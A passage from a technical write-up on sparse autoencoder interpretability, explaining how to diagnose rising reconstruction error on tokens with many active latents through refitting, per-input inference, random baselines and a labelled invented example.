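7. Repeat the test with a larger dictionary at a similar average L0. If the error on high-L0 tokens falls, missing features are a likely cause.

Steps 4 and 6 reduce the error even when there was nothing to correct. Fitting *n* unrelated directions in *d* dimensions removes about *n/d* of any leftover vector. In 2,304 dimensions, that is 8.7% for 200 latents and 1.7% for 40. Tokens with more active latents therefore gain more from refitting by chance alone. Repeating each step with random directions in place of the latents would give a baseline.

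Step 6 also needs to account for the average effect of a larger budget. When Delisle and Tan doubled the budget of their GPT-2 SAEs from 64 to 128, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 24%. Doubling the number of latents in the dictionary instead reduced it by 12%. A general improvement like this isn't evidence about crowded tokens, which have to improve more than other tokens do, and by a larger margin than the random baseline would produce. The larger budget should also stay well below the width of the layer. Gao and colleagues found that the trends in their quality measures broke down as L0 approached the width, where many latents fired on a large share of tokens.

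### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a JumpReLU SAE on a layer with 2,304 dimensions gives the following normalised errors for two groups of tokens with similar position, size and frequency.

| Step | Tokens with L0 near 40 | Tokens with L0 near 120 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| Strengths refitted | 19% | 27% | 8 points |
| Per-input inference, same number of latents | 18% | 20% | 2 points |
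| Per-input inference, 50% more latents | 16% | 18% | 2 points |

Reconstruction error rises with L0, and it still rises after grouping. Refitting the latent strengths narrows the gap by 4 points. A little over 1 point of that is due to chance, because refitting 120 latents removes about 5% of the leftover error by chance, compared with less than 2% for 40 latents.

Per-input inference narrows the gap by another 6 points with the same dictionary and the same number of latents, so neither missing features nor a budget shortage can explain that improvement. The extra latents in the last step help both groups equally, so there is no sign that the budget was especially short on high-L0 tokens. The most likely explanation is that the one-step encoder selected latents poorly when many were competing.

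Different results in the last two rows would have changed the diagnosis. If per-input inference had left the errors at 19% and 27%, and the extra latents had then lowered them to 17% and 19%, a budget shortage would be the better explanation. If neither step had narrowed the gap, a larger dictionary would be the next thing to try.

A smaller gap shows only that the dictionary can better reproduce activations with many active features. The new latents may still be the wrong ones, as with matching pursuit on SynthSAEBench.

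### From pattern to likely cause

The table assumes that the tokens have already been grouped and that each improvement exceeds its random baseline.

| Normalised error as L0 rises | Likely cause | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | The dictionary lacks a similar share of features on every token, or its directions are inaccurate | L0 doesn't follow *k* |
| Falls | Low-L0 tokens contain features that the dictionary lacks | Massive activations remain in the sample |
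| Rises overall but not within groups | Position, activation size or token frequency | Each group covers too narrow a range of L0 |
| Rises, and refitting the strengths removes most of the rise | Right latents with wrong strengths, because of interference or shrinkage | Wrong latents that happen to fit well |
| Rises, and only per-input inference removes most of it | The encoder chooses the wrong latents | Per-input inference reconstructs well from wrong latents |
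| Rises, and extra latents help high-L0 tokens most | Budget shortage | Extra latents stand in for missing features |
| Rises, and only a larger dictionary helps | Crowded tokens contain more rare features | The larger dictionary has blended latents for common combinations |
| Rises, and nothing helps | Too many active features for any decoder, or structure that is not a sparse sum | Inaccurate directions on crowded tokens |

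The refitted strengths help to separate shrinkage from interference. Shrinkage makes nearly all the strengths too low, so refitting raises them, whereas interference between random directions makes some too high and others too low.

The last row matters most for overload and is also the least certain. If every method fails on real activations, the features may be unrecoverable at that width, or every method may have used the same poor dictionary.

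Engels and colleagues' activations with known content suggest a way to test part of this. A researcher can take an SAE's reconstruction of a real token and pass it through the SAE again. The active features are then known exactly, because they are the latents that built the reconstruction, and they occur in combinations drawn from real text. The researcher can then plot precision and recall against the true number of active latents. If recall drops as that number rises, the encoder has more trouble identifying its own latents when many are active. Running per-input inference on the same activations with the same dictionary would show whether any of that loss is avoidable. This test is easier than the real task because features missing from the dictionary are also missing from the reconstruction, so they can't interfere. A drop in recall would therefore be strong evidence of a problem on real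 tokens, but even without a drop, the missing features could still cause one.
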